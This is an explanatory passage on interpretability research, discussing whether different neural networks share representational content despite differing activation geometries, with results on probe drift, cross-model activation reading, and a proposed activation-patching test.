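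Two networks can also have the same content when their geometries differ. Suppose a second network multiplies the second number in each activation by 10, so that (3, 4) becomes (3, 40), and its next layer checks whether that number is greater than 30 instead of 3. Every decision comes out the same, although the distances and angles between activations change. Something similar happens as a model trains. Dingeto found that probes fitted to a model at one stage fell to nearly chance accuracy after 1,500 more training steps. A linear translation with a constant shift, fitted on pairs of activations from before and after, restored their accuracy in all nine cases. A rotation, which preserves all distances and angles, recovered only about half of the lost accuracy.

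A more direct test of translation is whether one network can use another's activations. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to answer questions about Llama's activations. It was right at most 20 per cent of the time on each of the six kinds of question, while a copy of Llama scored between 41 and 84 per cent. Zhao and colleagues had more success with Qwen3-4B. After reward training, it recovered slightly more information from the activations of Mistral-Small-24B, a model six times its size, than a copy of Mistral did. The failure with Ministral therefore doesn't show that activations are unreadable to other networks. But Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on activations paired with their source texts, and the pairing supplied some of the information that an unpaired translation would have to get from geometry alone.

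To test whether a translation preserves content, researchers could insert a translated activation into the second network and see what it does. If the first model represents Toledo as the capital of Spain, the second model should then give directions to Toledo when someone asks for the capital, but still answer correctly about Segovia. A translator that only placed the vector among other Spanish cities would match the geometry fairly well, but the second model might still give directions to Madrid, based on its own knowledge.
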